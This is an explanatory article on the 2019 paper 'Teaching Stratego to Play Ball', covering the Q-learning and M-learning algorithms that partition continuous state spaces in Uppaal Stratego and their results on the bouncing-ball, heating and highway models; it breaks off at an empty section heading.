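# "Teaching Stratego to Play Ball": learning near-optimal control in continuous state spaces

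## The control problem and the tool the paper extended

Controller synthesis automatically constructs a control program from a mathematical model of the system to be controlled. The system may be a heated house, a car that follows another car, or a ball that a piston must keep in the air. At regular intervals, the program reads the system's state and picks an action. What happens next depends partly on chance, and costs add up over time. The aim is to find a rule for picking actions that keeps the total cost low on average. Such a rule is hard to compute when the state consists of real numbers, such as temperatures, distances and speeds, because there are infinitely many states and no table can hold the best action for each.

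*Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) proposed two learning algorithms for this case. Both divide the state space into smaller and smaller regions as they learn, and on most of the test models they found better strategies than the older algorithms in the same software, Uppaal Stratego. Four of the six authors, Manfred Jaeger, Peter Gjøl Jensen, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Jakob Haahr Taankvist, worked at Aalborg University in Denmark. Axel Legay had posts at Aalborg and at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, and Sean Sedwards worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ATVA 2019, a symposium on automated verification held in Taipei from 28 to 31 October. UPPAAL's release notes list both algorithms in a version from February 2019, with a remark that the paper was still under review. Stratego has since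 become part of the main program, Uppaal 5.

### States, strategies and expected cost

The usual model for decisions under chance is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, 2020) sets out the simplest form, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the MDP gives the probability $P_a(s,s')$ that the next state will be $s'$, and the cost $C(s,a)$ of the step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, gives the action to take in each state.

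Their example of a system that does not fit this form is a walker who must cross a finishing line at distance 1 before time 1. A fast step costs 3 and a slow step costs 1, and both cover an uncertain distance in an uncertain time. A walker who is behind schedule should take fast steps, and one who is ahead can take slow steps to reduce the total cost. The right choice therefore depends on position and time together, and both are real numbers.

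The 2019 paper works with a class of models that allows this, the Euclidean MDP. It has six parts:

- $S$, the state space, is a bounded and closed part of $K$-dimensional space, so that a state is a list of $K$ real numbers.
- $Act$ is a finite set of actions.
- $s_{init}$ is the state in which every run starts.
- $T$ is the transition density. A single point in a continuous space normally has probability zero, so $T(s,a)$ spreads probability over $S$ as a density, and its integral over any part of $S$ is the probability that the next state lies in that part.
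- $C(s,a,t)$ is the cost of a step from state $s$ to state $t$ under action $a$.
- $G$ is the set of goal states.

A run is a sequence of states and actions, and its cost is the sum of the step costs up to the first goal state. A "goal" state here is any state that ends the sum, even if it is a disastrous outcome.

A strategy $\sigma$ may be random. The number $\sigma(s)(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends on the current state alone, which is less of a restriction than it seems, since a modeller can add the time as one more dimension of the state. The expected cost $E_\sigma(s)$ of reaching a goal state from $s$ is zero if $s$ is already in $G$, and otherwise it satisfies

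$$E_\sigma(s) = \sum_{a \in Act} \sigma(s)(a) \int_{t \in S} T(s,a)(t)\,\bigl(C(s,a,t) + E_\sigma(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The bracket contains the cost of one step to a state $t$ plus the expected cost of continuing from $t$. The integral averages this over all possible next states, weighted by the density $T(s,a)$. The sum then averages over the actions, weighted by the probabilities the strategy assigns to them. The control problem is to find the strategy that minimizes $E_\sigma(s_{init})$.

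The unknown function $E_\sigma$ appears on both sides of the equation, once inside an integral. This is a Volterra integral equation, which usually has no closed-form solution. Jaeger and colleagues assume a solution exists for every strategy they consider, and they approximate it.

A toy model from the same paper illustrates the quantities involved. The state is a single clock $x$ between 0 and 10, which starts at 0, and a run ends once $x$ is above 9. Action $a$ resets the clock to 0 at no cost. Action $b$ leaves the clock where it is and costs 15. After either action, the clock advances to a random value between its current reading and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit of time. Resetting loses little progress early on, but near the end it loses enough that $b$ is worth its cost. Even in this one-dimensional model, the difficulty is in choosing the value of $x$ at which to switch from $a$ to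 $b$. Choosing between the actions by coin flip has an expected cost of about 81.73. Switching at 7 lowers this to about 51.91, and the learned strategy, which switches at 4.8, lowers it to about 48.16.

### Stratego before 2019

Uppaal is a model checker, a program that checks whether a property holds in every possible behaviour of a formal model. Its models are timed automata, diagrams of locations and transitions with clocks that run in real time. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) combined two offshoots of Uppaal with a learning method. Uppaal Tiga computes strategies for games between a controller and an opponent, and Uppaal SMC estimates probabilities and costs from simulated random runs.

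Stratego works in two stages from a single model with probabilities and prices, which the user supplies. In the first stage, the tool ignores both and treats the model as a timed game against the environment, an opponent that may do anything with a nonzero probability. Tiga solves this game for a safety requirement or a deadline. It produces a most permissive strategy, which gives, for each state, every action from which the controller can still meet the requirement whatever the environment does. In the second stage, the tool restores the probabilities and prices, and the learning method searches for a strategy with low average cost that uses only these actions, so any strategy it finds still meets the requirement. As Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) explain in *SOS*, the tool can ignore the probabilities at first because safety depends only on which events are possible, while average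 cost depends on how likely they are.

The UPPAAL website illustrates the effect with a traveller who must arrive within 60 minutes. A bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car takes about 20, but has a 1 in 11 chance of meeting heavy traffic, in which case it may take up to 140. A train is fast unless the operator cancels it. The safe strategy from the first stage, choosing randomly among its permitted actions, takes about 33 minutes on average. Learning alone, without the first stage, finds a strategy that averages 15.4 minutes but arrives on time with a probability of only about 0.94. Learning within the safe strategy keeps the guarantee of arriving on time and averages 22.4 minutes, seven more than learning alone. Simulation found no late arrivals with this strategy.

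Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021) applied the same scheme to a practical problem in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*. They first ruled out an emergency overflow of the pond, then minimized the pollution that reaches the stream.

The 2019 algorithms replace the learning method of the second stage. Their predecessors, which the 2019 paper calls the D-algorithms, date from 2014, when David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, extended an earlier technique for finite MDPs to models with clocks. They work in a loop:

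1. The starting point is a strategy that picks uniformly at random among the actions that the most permissive safe strategy allows.
2. The program simulates a batch of runs under the current strategy. In the 2014 experiments a batch had 2,000 runs.
3. A filter keeps only the cheapest runs of the batch.
4. For each location of the automaton, the program collects the actions that these runs took there, along with the clock values at that moment, and fits a new random strategy to them.
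5. The program makes the new strategy deterministic by always taking its most probable action, and estimates its cost on fresh runs.
6. If the cost has fallen, the new strategy replaces the old one. After too many failures in a row the loop goes back to the uniform strategy, so as to escape from a local minimum, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds or resets.

David and colleagues offered three ways to do the fitting. The first summarizes the clock values at which the good runs took an action by their mean and covariance matrix, and makes the action more probable the closer the current values are to that cluster. The second is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the clock values into a probability using an S-shaped curve, so the boundary between two actions is always a straight line or a flat plane. The third builds a binary tree. It picks the leaves where many good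 runs took an action other than the preferred one, tries splitting each clock's range at its midpoint, and keeps the split that best separates the actions.

This worked well on the 2014 problems. In a small example with a known optimum of 204, the three variants reached between 203.7 and 206.3, while random choice reached 404.3. On three small scheduling problems, they found the same strategies as an exact method in at most 70 seconds; the exact method took between 176 and 8,548 seconds.

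All three variants, however, treat control as a classification problem. They record which actions the best runs took but do not estimate what an action costs. A run can be among the lowest-cost ones because of good decisions or good luck, and the filter does not distinguish between the two. David and colleagues held that their method would converge to the optimal strategy as long as the controller always either acts at once or waits for the environment. Jaeger and colleagues found models, including the bouncing ball, on which the method showed no sign of converging, and they suspected that the filter was the cause.

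### The case for a new method

Most machine learning starts from data recorded in the real world. For many cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery, it is impractical to record enough data. Learning to drive this way, for example, would involve many crashes. But an accurate formal model often exists, and simulating it can produce as many runs as computing time allows. Jaeger and colleagues call this approach in-silico synthesis. A strategy that performs well in simulation will perform well in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate.

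The harder choice was how to represent the expected cost as a function of the state, which reinforcement learning calls the value function. Traditional linear approximation uses a weighted sum of a few chosen features of the state. The authors considered this too rigid because the value function in typical models of physical systems is far from linear and has several peaks and valleys. Neural networks can represent such shapes, and by 2019 they had learned to play video games at a human level. But the authors objected that a strategy represented by a neural network is hard to verify and comes without safety guarantees.

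"Teaching Stratego to Play Ball" uses a partition of the state space into boxes, with one cost estimate for each action in each box. With enough boxes, the partition can approximate any reasonable shape. It also resembles the regions and zones, sets of clock values, that model checkers for timed systems already use. The argument against neural networks thus rests on verification rather than performance. The paper has no experiment comparing partitions with neural networks, and it leaves both that comparison and verification of the learned strategies to later work.

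### The bouncing ball

In the example that gave the paper its title, a ball bounces on the floor and a piston above it can hit it downwards. The controller must keep the ball bouncing. Each hit incurs a penalty, and it has an effect only if the ball is above a certain height. Jaeger and colleagues describe the model mostly in words, with versions for one, two and three balls. The exact numbers that follow come from a later paper by the Aalborg group, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which specifies the model for a single ball. The 2019 version may have differed in detail.

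The state consists of the height $p$ in metres, the velocity $v$ in metres per second (positive when the ball rises) and the time. The ball starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 m. Between events, the height changes at the rate $v$, and gravity reduces $v$ by 9.81 m/s every second. When the ball reaches the floor, the velocity changes sign and is multiplied by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97. Since the height of a bounce is proportional to the square of the speed, the ball loses between 6 and 28 per cent of its height with each bounce.

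Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks one of two actions, hit or no-hit. A hit does nothing below 4 m. Above that, its effect depends on how the ball is moving:

| Ball at 4 m or higher | Velocity after a hit |
|---|---|
| Falling at 4 m/s or less | −4 m/s |
| Falling faster than 4 m/s | unchanged |
| Rising at speed $v$ | random, between $-v-4$ and $-0.9v-4$ |

The timing of a hit therefore matters a lot. Hitting the ball at the top of its flight, when it is momentarily still, adds as much energy as raising it 0.8 m. The same hit while the ball is rising at 5 m/s sends it down at 8.5 to 9 m/s, which adds the equivalent of 2.4 to 2.9 m.

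Each hit adds 1 to the cost, whether or not it has any effect, and the no-hit action adds nothing. The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the floor and moves at 1 m/s or less, and a step into such a state adds another 1,000. A run ends when the ball dies or when 120 seconds have passed, so the goal set $G$ contains both the dead states and the states at the time limit. The controller is allowed to let the ball die, and only the penalty discourages it. With these costs, the near-optimal strategy that Brorholt and colleagues learned with Stratego chooses to hit about 48 times in 120 seconds, out of 1,200 decisions.

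The ball problem has only two actions and a few real numbers as its state, but its value function is irregular in the way the authors had in mind. Once the ball's bounces no longer reach 4 m, no hit can keep it bouncing, and the penalty of 1,000 is certain unless the 120 seconds run out first. A ball that rises slightly higher can be kept going at the cost of a few hits. The expected cost therefore jumps by hundreds between states a few centimetres apart, and the omitted or badly timed hit that makes the penalty unavoidable may come several bounces before the ball stops.

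## Learning a strategy while dividing the state space

A good partition has small regions where the expected cost changes abruptly, as it does for a ball that only just reaches 4 m, and large regions elsewhere. Computing the highest and lowest transition probabilities and costs within each region could reveal where these changes occur, but this problem is undecidable in general for the stochastic hybrid systems that Uppaal can describe, meaning that no program can solve it for every model. Jaeger and colleagues therefore learn the partition from simulated runs, along with the strategy. Their algorithms start with the state space undivided and split a region in two once the costs sampled in its halves differ enough.

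The algorithms update a few running statistics after each step and then discard its data, so the work per step does not grow as training continues. This rules out the classical methods for growing decision trees, which often need a whole batch of samples in memory.

### Q-learning, one run at a time

Q-learning dates from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. It estimates a Q-value $Q_a(\nu)$ for each action $a$ and region $\nu$, which is the expected cost of taking $a$ in $\nu$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It learns these values directly from sampled costs, without estimating how likely each transition is. The 2019 version works as follows:

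1. Each action starts with a single region that covers the whole state space, with a Q-value of 0. The first strategy picks uniformly at random among the actions.
2. The program simulates one run under the current strategy, from the initial state to a goal state.
3. It replays the run backwards, from the last step to the first, and at each step updates the Q-value of the action taken, in the region where the step began.
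4. After each update, it tests whether to split that region.
5. It turns the Q-values into action probabilities, which form the strategy for the next run.
6. When the training budget runs out, it makes the strategy deterministic. In each state the controller now takes the action with the lowest Q-value, and a random choice breaks ties.

Suppose that a run contains a step from state $s$ to state $t$ under action $a$, and that $s$ lies in region $\nu$. The algorithm first forms a new cost estimate from this one step:

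$$c = C(s,a,t) + \min_{a'} Q_{a'}(t) .$$

Here $Q_{a'}(t)$ is the Q-value of action $a'$ in the region that contains $t$, and the minimum is 0 if $t$ is a goal state. (The printed pseudocode makes no exception for goal states, and it looks up the region of $t$ only in the partition of action $a$, although each action has its own. An implementation has to correct both.) The algorithm then moves the old Q-value towards $c$:

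$$F_a(\nu) \leftarrow \min\bigl(F_a(\nu)+1,\;R\bigr), \qquad Q_a(\nu) \leftarrow \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{F_a(\nu)}\Bigr)\,Q_a(\nu) + \frac{1}{F_a(\nu)}\,c .$$

$F_a(\nu)$ counts the updates of the region up to a cap $R$. Without the cap, the Q-value would be the plain average of all the estimates. The authors set $R = 2$, so the first sample replaces the initial 0 and every later sample gets a weight of one half. If the old value is 60, the step has a cost of 1 and the lowest Q-value in the next state is 40, then $c$ is 41 and the new value is $\tfrac12 \cdot 60 + \tfrac12 \cdot 41 = 50.5$.

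Because the cap is so low, old samples quickly lose influence. The latest sample has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/8, and all samples older than the last ten together weigh less than a thousandth. This helps early in training, when the first estimates rest on Q-values that are still 0 and every split changes which states a region covers. But it also keeps the Q-values noisy. If the samples were independent and had variance $v$, the variance of the Q-value would never fall below $v/3$, however long the training. Two actions with similar true costs can therefore keep changing rank, and the final choice between them depends partly on the last few samples.

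The backward order lets the outcome of a run affect its earlier steps at once. In forward order, a penalty at the end would change only the value of the last region, and its effect would move back one step per run. Even in backward order, averaging weakens the effect at each step. If every step begins in a different region, an unexpected penalty of 1,000 raises the value for the last step by 500, for the step before it by at most 250, and for the tenth step from the end by at most 1. In the ball model, it therefore takes many runs before the penalty shows up in the Q-values for a fatal mistake several bounces earlier.

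Jaeger and colleagues say that they normalize Q-values into weights for a random strategy, but they do not give the formula for the action probabilities. Some randomness is essential during training because an action with an unluckily high estimate can recover only if it is tried again.

### Where to cut

The toy model with the clock shows most clearly why each action has its own partition. Resetting the clock has the same expected cost at every reading up to 9, because the clock restarts from 0 regardless. The expected cost of leaving the clock alone falls as the reading rises. Resetting therefore needs only one region, while leaving the clock alone needs many. A shared partition would also split the reset action's region, and the algorithm would have to learn the same cost separately in each part, from fewer samples.

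Each region has one candidate cut per dimension of the state. A cut is a value $b$ that separates the states whose coordinate is at most $b$ (the left half) from the rest (the right half). In the ball model, each region thus has candidate cuts by height, velocity and time. All regions are boxes, so a slanted boundary between two actions requires a staircase of small boxes. Jaeger and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that a decision tree can store such a partition, with the regions as its leaves. One half of a candidate cut may contain only states that the system can never reach, so the algorithm occasionally moves $b$ based on the number of samples on each side and restarts the statistics for that cut.

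For each half of each candidate cut, the program keeps a mean $m$, a variance $v$ and a count $f$ of the sampled costs. The paper's highway model has 18 dimensions, so every region has 36 halves. The program updates these statistics with a blend of the sampled cost $c$ and the mean so far, $(1-\tfrac1f)\,m + \tfrac1f\,c$, rather than with $c$ itself. If this rule is followed exactly as written, the mean moves by only $(c-m)/(f(f+1))$, which after ten samples is less than a hundredth of the difference, and the recorded variance shrinks towards zero whatever the true spread of the costs. The statistics of the halves would then depend mostly on the earliest samples, while the Q-value of the whole region depends on the latest ones.

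### The tests and their verdicts

After each update, the program compares the two halves of a candidate cut using two quantities. The quantity $W$ has the form of the statistic in a two-sample t-test:

$$W = \frac{m'-m''}{\sqrt{f'v'+f''v''}}\;\sqrt{\frac{f'+f''-2}{1/f'+1/f''}} ,$$

where one prime marks the left half and two primes the right half. It measures the gap between the two means relative to the spread of the costs, and it grows with the number of samples. Suppose the means are 40 and 50 and both variances are 100. With 5 samples on each side, the size of $W$ is 1.4, and with 20 it is 3.1.

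The quantity $KS$ imitates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and can therefore detect a difference in spread between halves with equal means. That test needs all the samples, which the program has discarded. The authors instead construct a triangular density for each half, with the recorded mean and variance, and take the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. They chose triangles for ease of computation, not because they expect costs to follow that shape. $KS$ is this gap multiplied by $f'f''/(f'+f'')$. With 20 samples on each side, the multiplier is 10, so a gap of 0.025 reaches the authors' limit of 0.25. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level would require a gap of about 0.43. The limit on $KS$ is thus a very weak filter once a region has a moderate number of samples.

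From $W$ and $KS$ the program derives one of four verdicts:

- The left half has a significantly lower mean cost.
- The right half has a significantly lower mean cost.
- The means are similar, but the distributions differ.
- There are too few data for a verdict, or the halves are alike.

The printed rule does not match the authors' verbal description of the verdicts. It has a lower threshold $t_l = 0.15$ and an upper threshold $t_u = 1.75$. It requires $W < t_l$ for a "significantly lower mean", although a small value of $W$ is evidence that the means are equal, and $W > t_u$ for "similar means", although a large value is evidence that they differ. The sign of $W$ causes a further problem, because whenever the left half has the lower mean, $W$ is negative and passes the test $W < t_l$ however small the difference. The earlier version of the paper has the same rule. If one ignores the sign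 of $W$ and swaps the two inequalities, the rule agrees with the description. The constants then make sense too, since 1.75 is close to the usual threshold for significance in a one-sided test and 0.15 means that the averages are practically equal, so a misprint is more likely than a faulty algorithm.

Even in the corrected form, the tests do not have the error rates of the textbook tests they are modelled on, because successive samples from a run depend on each other, the Q-values inside $c$ change during training, and the costs may not be normally distributed. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they offer only heuristics. Each test also uses only the costs of one action, so the algorithm may keep splitting a region where those costs vary, even if the same action is best throughout.

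### From verdicts to a split

A single verdict does not trigger a split, because the sampled costs fluctuate too much. For each candidate cut, the program keeps a smoothed count between 0 and 1 for each of the three informative verdicts. When one of them occurs, its count $x$ rises to $x + (1-x)\nabla$, and the other two counts shrink by the factor $1-\nabla$. The fourth verdict, "no difference", leaves all three as they are. After $n$ equal verdicts in a row, a count that started at 0 has reached

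$$1-(1-\nabla)^n .$$

The program splits the region when a count reaches a threshold $\psi$. If several cuts qualify at once, it picks one at random.

Jaeger and colleagues chose the constants in a first round of experiments:

| Constant | Role | Q-learning | M-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | cap on the update count | 2 | none |
| $t_l$ | lower threshold for $W$ | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| $t_u$ | upper threshold for $W$ | 1.75 | 1.8 |
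| $q$ | limit for $KS$ | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| $\nabla$ | smoothing weight | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| $d$ | not defined | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The list gives no value for $\psi$ but includes a constant $d$ that appears in none of the formulas. Perhaps $d$ is the missing threshold. If so, Q-learning needs 228 identical verdicts in a row to split a region, and M-learning needs 2. A contrary verdict just before the threshold would set Q-learning back by 55 verdicts, so it would split only where the evidence is nearly unanimous. In a full run of the 2023 ball model, the random strategy takes each action about 600 times, so the first split could come within a single run. Later splits take longer because the samples spread over more regions. If each action had 100 regions that were sampled equally often, 228 verdicts in each region would take at least 38 such runs.

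But $d$ could also be a discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. UPPAAL's release notes for the two algorithms list a filter value and a discount as separate options. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a cost 100 steps ahead would count for 37 per cent of its size, and the algorithm would minimize the expected discounted cost instead of the expected cost that the paper defines.

After a split, each half becomes a separate region. Its Q-value starts at the mean recorded for that half, and its count starts at the number of samples there, so learning does not start from zero. With $R = 2$, however, the next sample makes up half of the new Q-value. The algorithm never merges regions, and the paper leaves simplifying the partition to future work.

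All runs start in the same state, so the partition also has many small regions in the parts of the state space that runs visit often and stays coarse elsewhere. In their 2020 follow-up paper, Jaeger and colleagues applied the method to the walker who must cross a line in time, and compared the learned strategy with strategies computed from cost bounds. In one region, the learned strategy takes the slow step where the computed ones take the fast step. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such differences to the common starting state, and do not consider this a drawback if the controller will only ever start there.

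### The open-source library

The authors published a C++ implementation of both algorithms as libprlearn, and a separate library for reading and processing the learned strategies. libprlearn is licensed under the LGPL, so others can use it in their own programs, including commercial ones. The licence on UPPAAL's download page for Stratego permits only non-profit research. The library's code is a better starting point for rebuilding the method than the paper, which leaves open the value of $\psi$, the role of $d$, the direction of the inequalities and the formula for the action probabilities.

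### M-learning

M-learning simulates runs and replays them backwards in the same way, but it takes a detour to the Q-values. It treats the regions as the states of a finite MDP and estimates that MDP from the runs. The method follows an algorithm by Strehl, Li and Littman and belongs to a family known as real-time dynamic programming. For each action $a$ and each pair of regions, the program counts the transitions $F_a(\nu,\nu')$ from $\nu$ to $\nu'$ and keeps their average cost $\hat C_a(\nu,\nu')$. The estimated probability of a transition is its share of all the transitions from $\nu$ under $a$:

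$$\hat P_a(\nu,\nu') = \frac{F_a(\nu,\nu')}{\sum_{\nu''} F_a(\nu,\nu'')} .$$

The Q-value then follows from these estimates:

$$Q_a(\nu) = \sum_{\nu'} \hat P_a(\nu,\nu')\,\Bigl(\hat C_a(\nu,\nu') + \min_{a'} Q_{a'}(\nu')\Bigr) .$$

This resembles the equation for the expected cost, but it sums over regions instead of integrating over states, and uses the best action instead of the strategy's average. At each step of the replay, the program also recomputes the Q-value of the best alternative to the action taken. Jaeger and colleagues added this second update to the original algorithm and found that it improved the results without much extra computation.

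The example used for Q-learning shows how M-learning differs. Suppose an action has been taken ten times from a region, always at a cost of 1. It led eight times to a region where the cheapest action costs 40, and twice to one where the cheapest costs 135. M-learning computes a Q-value of $0.8 \cdot 41 + 0.2 \cdot 136 = 60$. An eleventh step to the cheaper region lowers this to 58.3, while one to the expensive region raises it to 66.9. Q-learning would move it further, to 50.5 or 98. If the program later learns that the cheapest action in the expensive region costs 85, M-learning's next recomputation gives 50. Q-learning would not use the new estimate until the action led to that region again.

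The split test also uses the estimated MDP. For each half of a candidate cut, the program records the step costs separately for each region the steps led to, adds that region's current Q-value, and combines the results into one mean and one variance. The combined variance includes the spread within each destination and the differences between destinations. Compared with Q-learning's test, this one is less affected by large swings in the Q-values of later states but more affected by errors in the combining. This may have made it possible to use a smoothing weight of 0.97, which smooths very little.

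### Choosing between the algorithms

M-learning learns more from each run than Q-learning because it keeps the information from every past sample and has no learning rate that discards it. But it needs more computation, since each update sums over all the regions an action has led to, and the split test repeats such sums for both halves of every candidate cut. It can also need more memory. Its table of transitions can grow with the square of the number of regions, whereas Q-learning stores one value and one count per region and action, apart from the split statistics.

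A split also disrupts M-learning more than Q-learning. Each new region takes over the outgoing transitions recorded for its half, with their counts halved so that new data weigh more. Incoming transitions are harder to handle, because the program did not record which half of the old region each step reached. It keeps the old region in the table as an ancestor and gives it the higher of the two halves' Q-values. Suppose 100 recorded steps led to a region that has since split into halves with costs of 40 and 80. All 100 now count as 80. If every later step reaches the half with cost 40, the average takes another 100 steps to fall to 60, whereas Q-learning with $R = 2$ would be within 0.1 of the correct value, 40, after ten.

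M-learning is thus the better choice in principle when simulation takes a lot of computation and a fairly stable partition describes the system well. Q-learning suits problems in which the partition must change a lot before it fits. Their results for the bouncing ball led Jaeger and colleagues to suspect that complicated cost functions also favour Q-learning, since it learns only the Q-values, not an explicit model of the transitions behind them. Q-learning remains in practical use. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) describes it, with online partition refinement, as Stratego's method for continuous state spaces.

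## Testing the learned strategies

Simulation can show that one strategy has a lower cost than another, but not how far the better one is from the optimum. Jaeger and colleagues give no optimal cost for any of the models in their main experiment, but the toy model with a single clock is simple enough to solve by hand.

### A model with a known optimum

In that model, action $a$ resets the clock $x$ at no cost, while action $b$ costs 15 and does not reset it. The learned strategy switches from $a$ to $b$ at 4.8 and has an expected cost of about 48.16. Jaeger and colleagues call this strategy optimal but do not prove it. The calculation below is not in their paper.

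Let $u = 10 - x$ be the distance from the top of the scale, and let $B(u)$ be the expected cost of choosing $b$ until the run ends. One step costs 15 plus an average of $u$ for the clock's advance, at 2 per unit of time. The new distance is uniform between 0 and $u$, and the run ends if it is below 1 (a reading above 9). So

$$B(u) = 15 + u + \frac{1}{u}\int_1^u B(w)\,dw .$$

Multiplying by $u$ and differentiating gives $B'(u) = 2 + 15/u$. At $u = 1$ the next step ends the run, so $B(1) = 16$ and

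$$B(u) = 14 + 2u + 15\ln u .$$

Now suppose the controller resets whenever the distance is at least $u$ and chooses $b$ whenever it is smaller. A reset has the same expected cost $A$ at every reading. The clock's advance after it costs 10 on average. With probability $(10-u)/10$ the clock stops where the controller resets again, and otherwise the controller pays $B$ or the run is over:

$$A = 10 + \frac{10-u}{10}\,A + \frac{1}{10}\int_1^u B(w)\,dw, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{100}{u} + u - 1 + 15\ln u .$$

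This is lowest where $u^2 + 15u - 100 = 0$, and the positive solution is $u = 5$. The optimal strategy therefore switches at $x = 5$, which gives a minimum of $24 + 15\ln 5$, or about 48.14. The learned strategy is 0.02 above that.

The formula also gives 51.81 for switching at 7, so the published estimate of 51.91 is off by 0.10. That error is five times the gap between the learned strategy and the optimum, so simulation of this precision could not have distinguished the two. The toy model is a lenient test. Switching anywhere between 4 and 6 gives a cost at most 0.65 above the optimum, so a learner can misplace the boundary by a full unit and still look nearly perfect. Such errors increase the cost much more in the bouncing ball model.

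### The main experiment

Jaeger and colleagues compared Q-learning, M-learning and the older D-algorithms on four families of models:

- **Bouncing ball.** One, two or three balls share one piston, and each stroke hits every ball within range.
- **Floor heating.** The controller runs about half of a house's heating for 24 hours, while simple on-off thermostats run the rest. The outdoor temperature follows a wave between roughly 0 and 10 degrees, and doors open and close at random. The cost measures discomfort.
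- **Highway.** A car shares two lanes with other cars that react to it partly at random. Its controller receives eight distance readings, their latest changes and the car's velocity, which makes 18 numbers, and picks one of nine accelerations. The cost is the time left in a 210-second episode when the car crashes, so a controller that never crashes scores 0.
- **House heating.** An industrial partner supplied a model of a modern one-family house without any randomness, in the form of a mixed integer linear program. An exact solver can find the optimum for such a program, but may be too slow for use in a controller.

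The training budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 runs. For each model and budget, the authors trained every algorithm 50 times with different random seeds and measured the average cost of each resulting strategy over 1,000 fresh runs. They report the 25 per cent quantile and the median of the 50 averages. The medians at 10,000 runs were:

| Model | M-learning | Q-learning | Best D-algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
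| One ball | 39 | 40 | 160 |
| Two balls | 102 | 76 | 6,015 |
| Three balls | 250 | 128 | 9,283 |
| Floor heating 1–5 | 267 | 278 | 310 |
| Floor heating 6–11 | 282 | 287 | 384 |
| Highway, three cars | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Highway, four cars | 12 | 22 | 71 |
| House heating 4500 | 22 | 26 | 35 |
| House heating 9500 | 61 | 70 | 75 |

The D-algorithms had two advantages. They learn in batches, so they received their budget in 20 batches, plus a second budget of the same size to check the intermediate strategies. They could therefore simulate twice as many runs as their rivals. The paper also reports only the best D-algorithm for each model and budget.

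Other choices worked against Jaeger and colleagues. They picked the "best" D-algorithm by its 25 per cent quantile, so another variant may have had a lower median. The batches were small, with 5 runs each at the lowest budget and 500 at the highest, whereas David and colleagues had used 2,000 in 2014. Jaeger and colleagues also set the constants of the new algorithms in preliminary experiments, without saying which models they used.

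Q-learning generally took 50 to 70 per cent of the D-algorithms' computing time, and M-learning 70 to 85 per cent. In an earlier manuscript by Jaeger and colleagues, floor heating 1–5 with 1,000 runs took 191 seconds with Q-learning, 205 with M-learning and 287 with the D-algorithms. Part of this gap may come from the extra checking runs. On the highway models, M-learning took up to five times as long as Q-learning, and "Teaching Stratego to Play Ball" does not explain why.

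### Why the older algorithms failed on the ball

The D-algorithms' median costs of 6,015 and 9,283 in the ball model are many times higher than the cost of a very simple strategy. *Solving Euclidean Markov Decision Processes with Neural Networks* (Eilertsen, 2021), a student project at Aalborg University, used the same family of models and found that a controller that hits at every decision has a cost of 399 with one, two or three balls.

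The opposite extreme is never to hit. According to the earlier manuscript, the model throws a dead ball back in, so one run can incur the death penalty several times. With the parameters published in 2023, a ball that nobody hits comes to rest after roughly 25 seconds, so it would die about five times in two minutes. With a budget of 500 runs, the D-algorithms' medians for one, two and three balls were 5,050, 10,103 and 15,155, almost exactly 5,050 per ball. These numbers fit a controller that hardly ever hits. The D-algorithms' last step always takes the more frequent action, so they could arrive at such a strategy if, in nearly every state, not hitting was slightly more frequent than hitting in the best runs.

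More data did not reliably help. With three balls, the D-algorithms' median fell to 1,043 at 1,000 runs and then rose at every larger budget. Jaeger and colleagues blame the filter for favouring lucky runs. Suppose a risky action costs 10 nine times out of ten and 1,000 otherwise, an average of 109, while a safe action always costs 50. If a batch tries both equally often and the filter keeps the lowest-cost third, every run it keeps is a lucky run of the risky action. Larger batches make this outcome more certain.

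This explanation is plausible, and the older method's weakness was no surprise. Larsen (2019) wrote in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* that it was known to sometimes get caught in local optima. But Jaeger and colleagues did not run the D-algorithms without the filter, so their experiments do not separate the filter's effect from that of the small batches or the fitting method. They also suspect that the D-algorithms' fixed state representation contributed to the decline with more balls.

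### How general the improvement is

At 10,000 runs, both new algorithms had lower medians than the D-algorithms on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, the three-car highway, the D-algorithms had lower values at every budget, for both reported quantiles. With 100 runs, their median was 0, meaning no crashes, compared with 163 for Q-learning and 138 for M-learning. Jaeger and colleagues describe the D-algorithms as diverging from the optimum on this model. The D-algorithms' median did rise to 13 at 1,000 runs, but it then fell to 6, below the 8 that Q-learning reached with its full budget.

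The D-algorithms also did better with few runs on some other models. On the four-car highway they led up to 2,500 runs, and both new algorithms overtook them only at 5,000. On floor heating 1–5 they led at 100 runs. A user whose model is slow to simulate might therefore still prefer the older method, except on problems like the ball.

Q-learning does not always improve with more data. On house heating 9500, its median fell from 77 to 59 over the first 1,000 runs and then climbed back to 70. One reason may be that the low cap on the update count leaves noise in the Q-values. The authors say that their controllers for the house are close enough to the optimum for the partner to use, but they publish no optimal costs for comparison, and the partner does not allow them to release the model.

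The published quantiles also leave out the worse half of the 50 trainings. For M-learning with three balls, a quarter of the trainings produced strategies with a cost of 154 or less, and half produced strategies with a cost of 250 or less. The rest could have any cost above 250, and a single training has an even chance of being among them. Training several times and testing each strategy on fresh runs reduces this risk but requires more simulation.

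### Comparison with neural networks

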